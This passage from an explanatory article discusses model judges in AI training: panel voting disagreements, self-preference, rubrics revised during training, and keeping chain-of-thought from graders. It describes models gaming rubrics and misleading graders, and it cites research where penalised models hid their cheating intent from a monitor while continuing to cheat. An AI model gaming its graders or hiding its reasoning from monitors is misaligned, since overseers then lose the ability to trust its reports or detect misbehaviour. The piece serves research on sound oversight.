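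In other settings judges disagree a lot, so the result depends on the voting rule. Qin and colleagues had three models judge whether each of the same 45 attack answers was dishonest. Claude Opus 5 flagged 15, GPT-5.6 Sol flagged 34 and Gemini 3.8 Flash flagged 30. A panel of the three would have flagged 15 answers if it required a unanimous vote, 28 if it required a majority, and 36 if one vote was enough. Nobody has established which of these counts is closest to the number of answers that were actually dishonest.

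The same study offers a small test of self-preference. Claude Opus 5 flagged 16 attack answers written by another copy of Opus 5 and 15 written by GPT-5.5, so it wasn't noticeably more lenient towards its own model's work. However, it was checking answers strictly against a written list, and self-preference may matter more when a judge just picks the answer it prefers.

Training against a panel of three such models would take a lot of compute, because each model would have to judge every answer. The panel would also stop being an independent check, since the policy would start to learn what all three judges overlook.

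### Judges that change during training

A model can learn to game a fixed rubric, so some developers revise the rubric during training, much as a tax authority closes loopholes as it finds them. One method compares the model's latest answers with reference answers and writes new criteria for the differences. Another, EvoRubrics, trains the rubric writer alongside the model.

*Rubric Armor* points out that these methods respond only to behaviour the policy has already produced, and that they tie rubric writing to training. A bad habit therefore earns rewards until a criterion catches it. Each revision of the rubric also changes what the score means, so a rising score alone doesn't show whether the answers have improved or the test has become easier. A fixed outside check solves that problem, provided its verdicts never enter the reward.

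Revision also leaves the judge open to capture if the ratings used to update it come from people whom the policy has already misled.

### Keeping the reasoning from the grader

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. OpenAI stated in September 2026 that it withholds this reasoning from its automated graders. A grader that reads the reasoning could sometimes spot a model planning to exploit the test. But if the grader's verdict feeds into the reward, training will also favour reasoning that looks good to the grader.

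Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* that a monitor could catch far more cheating on programming tasks when it read the model's reasoning as well as its actions. When they penalised the model for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, the model learned to hide the intention and often kept cheating.

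Withholding the model's reasoning gives the grader less useful evidence and may let some cheating earn a reward, but it makes the reasoning more likely to be an honest record that people and separate monitoring systems can examine afterwards. A persuasive final answer can still mislead the grader, and training on final answers may gradually change the reasoning that leads to them.
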